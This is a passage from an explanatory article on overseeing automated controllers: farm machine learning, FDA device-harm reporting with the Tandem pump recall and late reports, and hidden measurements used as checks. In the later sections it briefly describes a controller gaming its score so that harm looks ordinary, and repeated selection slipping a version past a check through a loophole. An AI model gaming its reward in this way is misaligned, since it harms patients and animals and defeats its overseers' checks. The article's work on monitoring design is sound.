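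A farmer wants to know what a system can do and when it fails, while a regulator or consumer may want to know how often the animals fall ill and how often a closed loop makes particular adjustments. Elliott and Werkheiser also want developers to disclose the unstated judgements built into a product. For example, a developer might consider detecting 95% of injuries good enough, while a farmer would want 99%. Among 1,000 injured animals, a system that detects 95% misses 50, and one that detects 99% misses 10.

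Owners have reasons to withhold such information. Figures on disease or injury could embarrass a farm, and outsiders may misread them. Companies also want to protect their designs. Developers of some machine learning systems may not know why their systems act as they do. Elliott and Werkheiser suggest that regulators, campaign groups, journalists or university engineers could verify claims when the parties don't trust each other.

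They also suggest using an open loop where people do not yet trust a closed one, so that the system reports a problem and the farmer investigates and decides what to do. Farmers could adopt machine learning gradually, first comparing its predictions with their own judgement. This would be somewhat less efficient, but it would give them a chance to notice a bad objective before it controlled anything. However, an open loop relies on the farmer responding, and the dairy farmers in Hogeveen's study did not follow up most of their alerts. An open loop could also be worse for the animal when a fault needs correcting within minutes.

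### Counting injuries after the sale

Medical devices have the most formal system for detecting harm in use. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned, must report this to FDA within 30 days. The limit is five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and some health facilities must also report, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily, as MedTech Dive explains. For years, the reports went into a database called MAUDE. In 2026 FDA launched a new system, AEMS, and planned to move device reports into it in May.

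Reports can document problems like the one that led to a recall of Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. The pump checks for blockages in the flow of insulin. In some pumps, this check gave false alarms and stopped the insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The company advised customers to stop using certain pumps and sent new instructions for the others. The monitor itself caused harm because it could stop the treatment, and a sleeping wearer might not restart it.

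The reports often arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. FDA received 71% on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's figure of over 1.2 million late reports appears to include these, but only about 600,000 were definitely late. Those 600,000 included 1,004 reports of deaths, or 7% of all deaths reported.

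Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Glucose monitors from Abbott and Dexcom and insulin pumps from Medtronic were among the devices with the most late reports. A late report does not always mean a company hid a known problem. BD, whose infusion pumps were also on the list, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a later search through two million service records. A newspaper investigation found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified FDA about crumbling foam in its breathing machines. Philips recalled more than 15 million machines in 2021.

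Many incidents never reach the database. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered harm or a problem linked to a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different surveys, whose results varied widely.

FDA also cannot calculate how common a problem is from these reports. Its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* attributes this to under-reporting, inaccuracies, a lack of proof that the device caused the event, and missing information on how often the device is used. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million events reported between 2015 and 2019. It also found just 215 reports for stand-alone medical software. The low count does not mean software is safe, because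 a faulty algorithm inside a pump would normally be reported as a pump problem.

These weaknesses make the system much better at finding strange failures than at finding an increase in a familiar harm. A false blockage alarm is easy to recognise. But if a new dosing algorithm raised severe lows from two to three per 100 users a year, it would cause 1,000 extra severe lows a year among 100,000 users, and each would look like the lows that people on insulin already have. The pump would pass inspection because it had followed its software correctly. A controller that gamed its score would probably leave the same evidence, familiar-looking harm and a pump with no fault.

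An editorial published with the BMJ study calls for active surveillance, which uses data from routine healthcare instead of waiting for someone to submit a report. For example, researchers could compare hospital admissions among users of two pump algorithms. They would have to adjust for differences between the users, but they could detect an increase in admissions that no individual doctor would notice.

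### Is a hidden measurement the best check?

Hospital admissions, stress hormones and the withheld fruit samples are all measurements that a controller neither receives nor gets rewarded for. They help detect gaming because the controller has no incentive to improve them. If one of them worsens while the controller's score rises, that is a warning. They also need not share the errors of the controller's sensors. HbA1c had both advantages in the insulin trials, but most of the anaesthesia trials had no comparable check.

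The case for withholding measurements from the controller is weaker for ordinary faults. Basu and colleagues corrected their simulated agent's overdosing by giving it more information. The tomato algorithms would probably have harvested at better times if they had received the fruit samples. Withholding a measurement can therefore cause mistakes that the measurement later reveals. A grower could share results from some plants with the controller and use results from other plants to check it.

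Samples also cost money and can miss a problem that affects few plants. If one plant in twenty is diseased, six plants chosen at random will all be healthy 74% of the time. With 50 plants, the chance falls to 8%, but 50 plants is a lot to pick bare every fortnight. Even a large sample would not catch Trigger's watering fault in time, because a potted tomato cannot wait two weeks for water. Catching fast faults requires live sensors whose readings can be compared with one another, while hidden measurements are better for detecting slow harm.

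A hidden measurement can also stop being independent if a company keeps discarding versions of its controller until one passes. This selection optimizes for the measurement less strongly than including it in the reward would, but after enough rounds, the chosen version may have passed by luck or through a loophole. The company would then need fresh samples, or a different measurement, held by someone who did not choose the controller.

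The hardest objection to monitoring is that nobody may have to act on what it finds. In the tomato contest, the rules deducted 10 cents per pot for an intervention, and Tomatonuts' profit was only about 14 cents per pot before any such deduction. On a farm, the owner may already know about the harm and accept it. Zuidhof's feeding station logged the hens' unfed visits, but nobody had to give them more food as a result.
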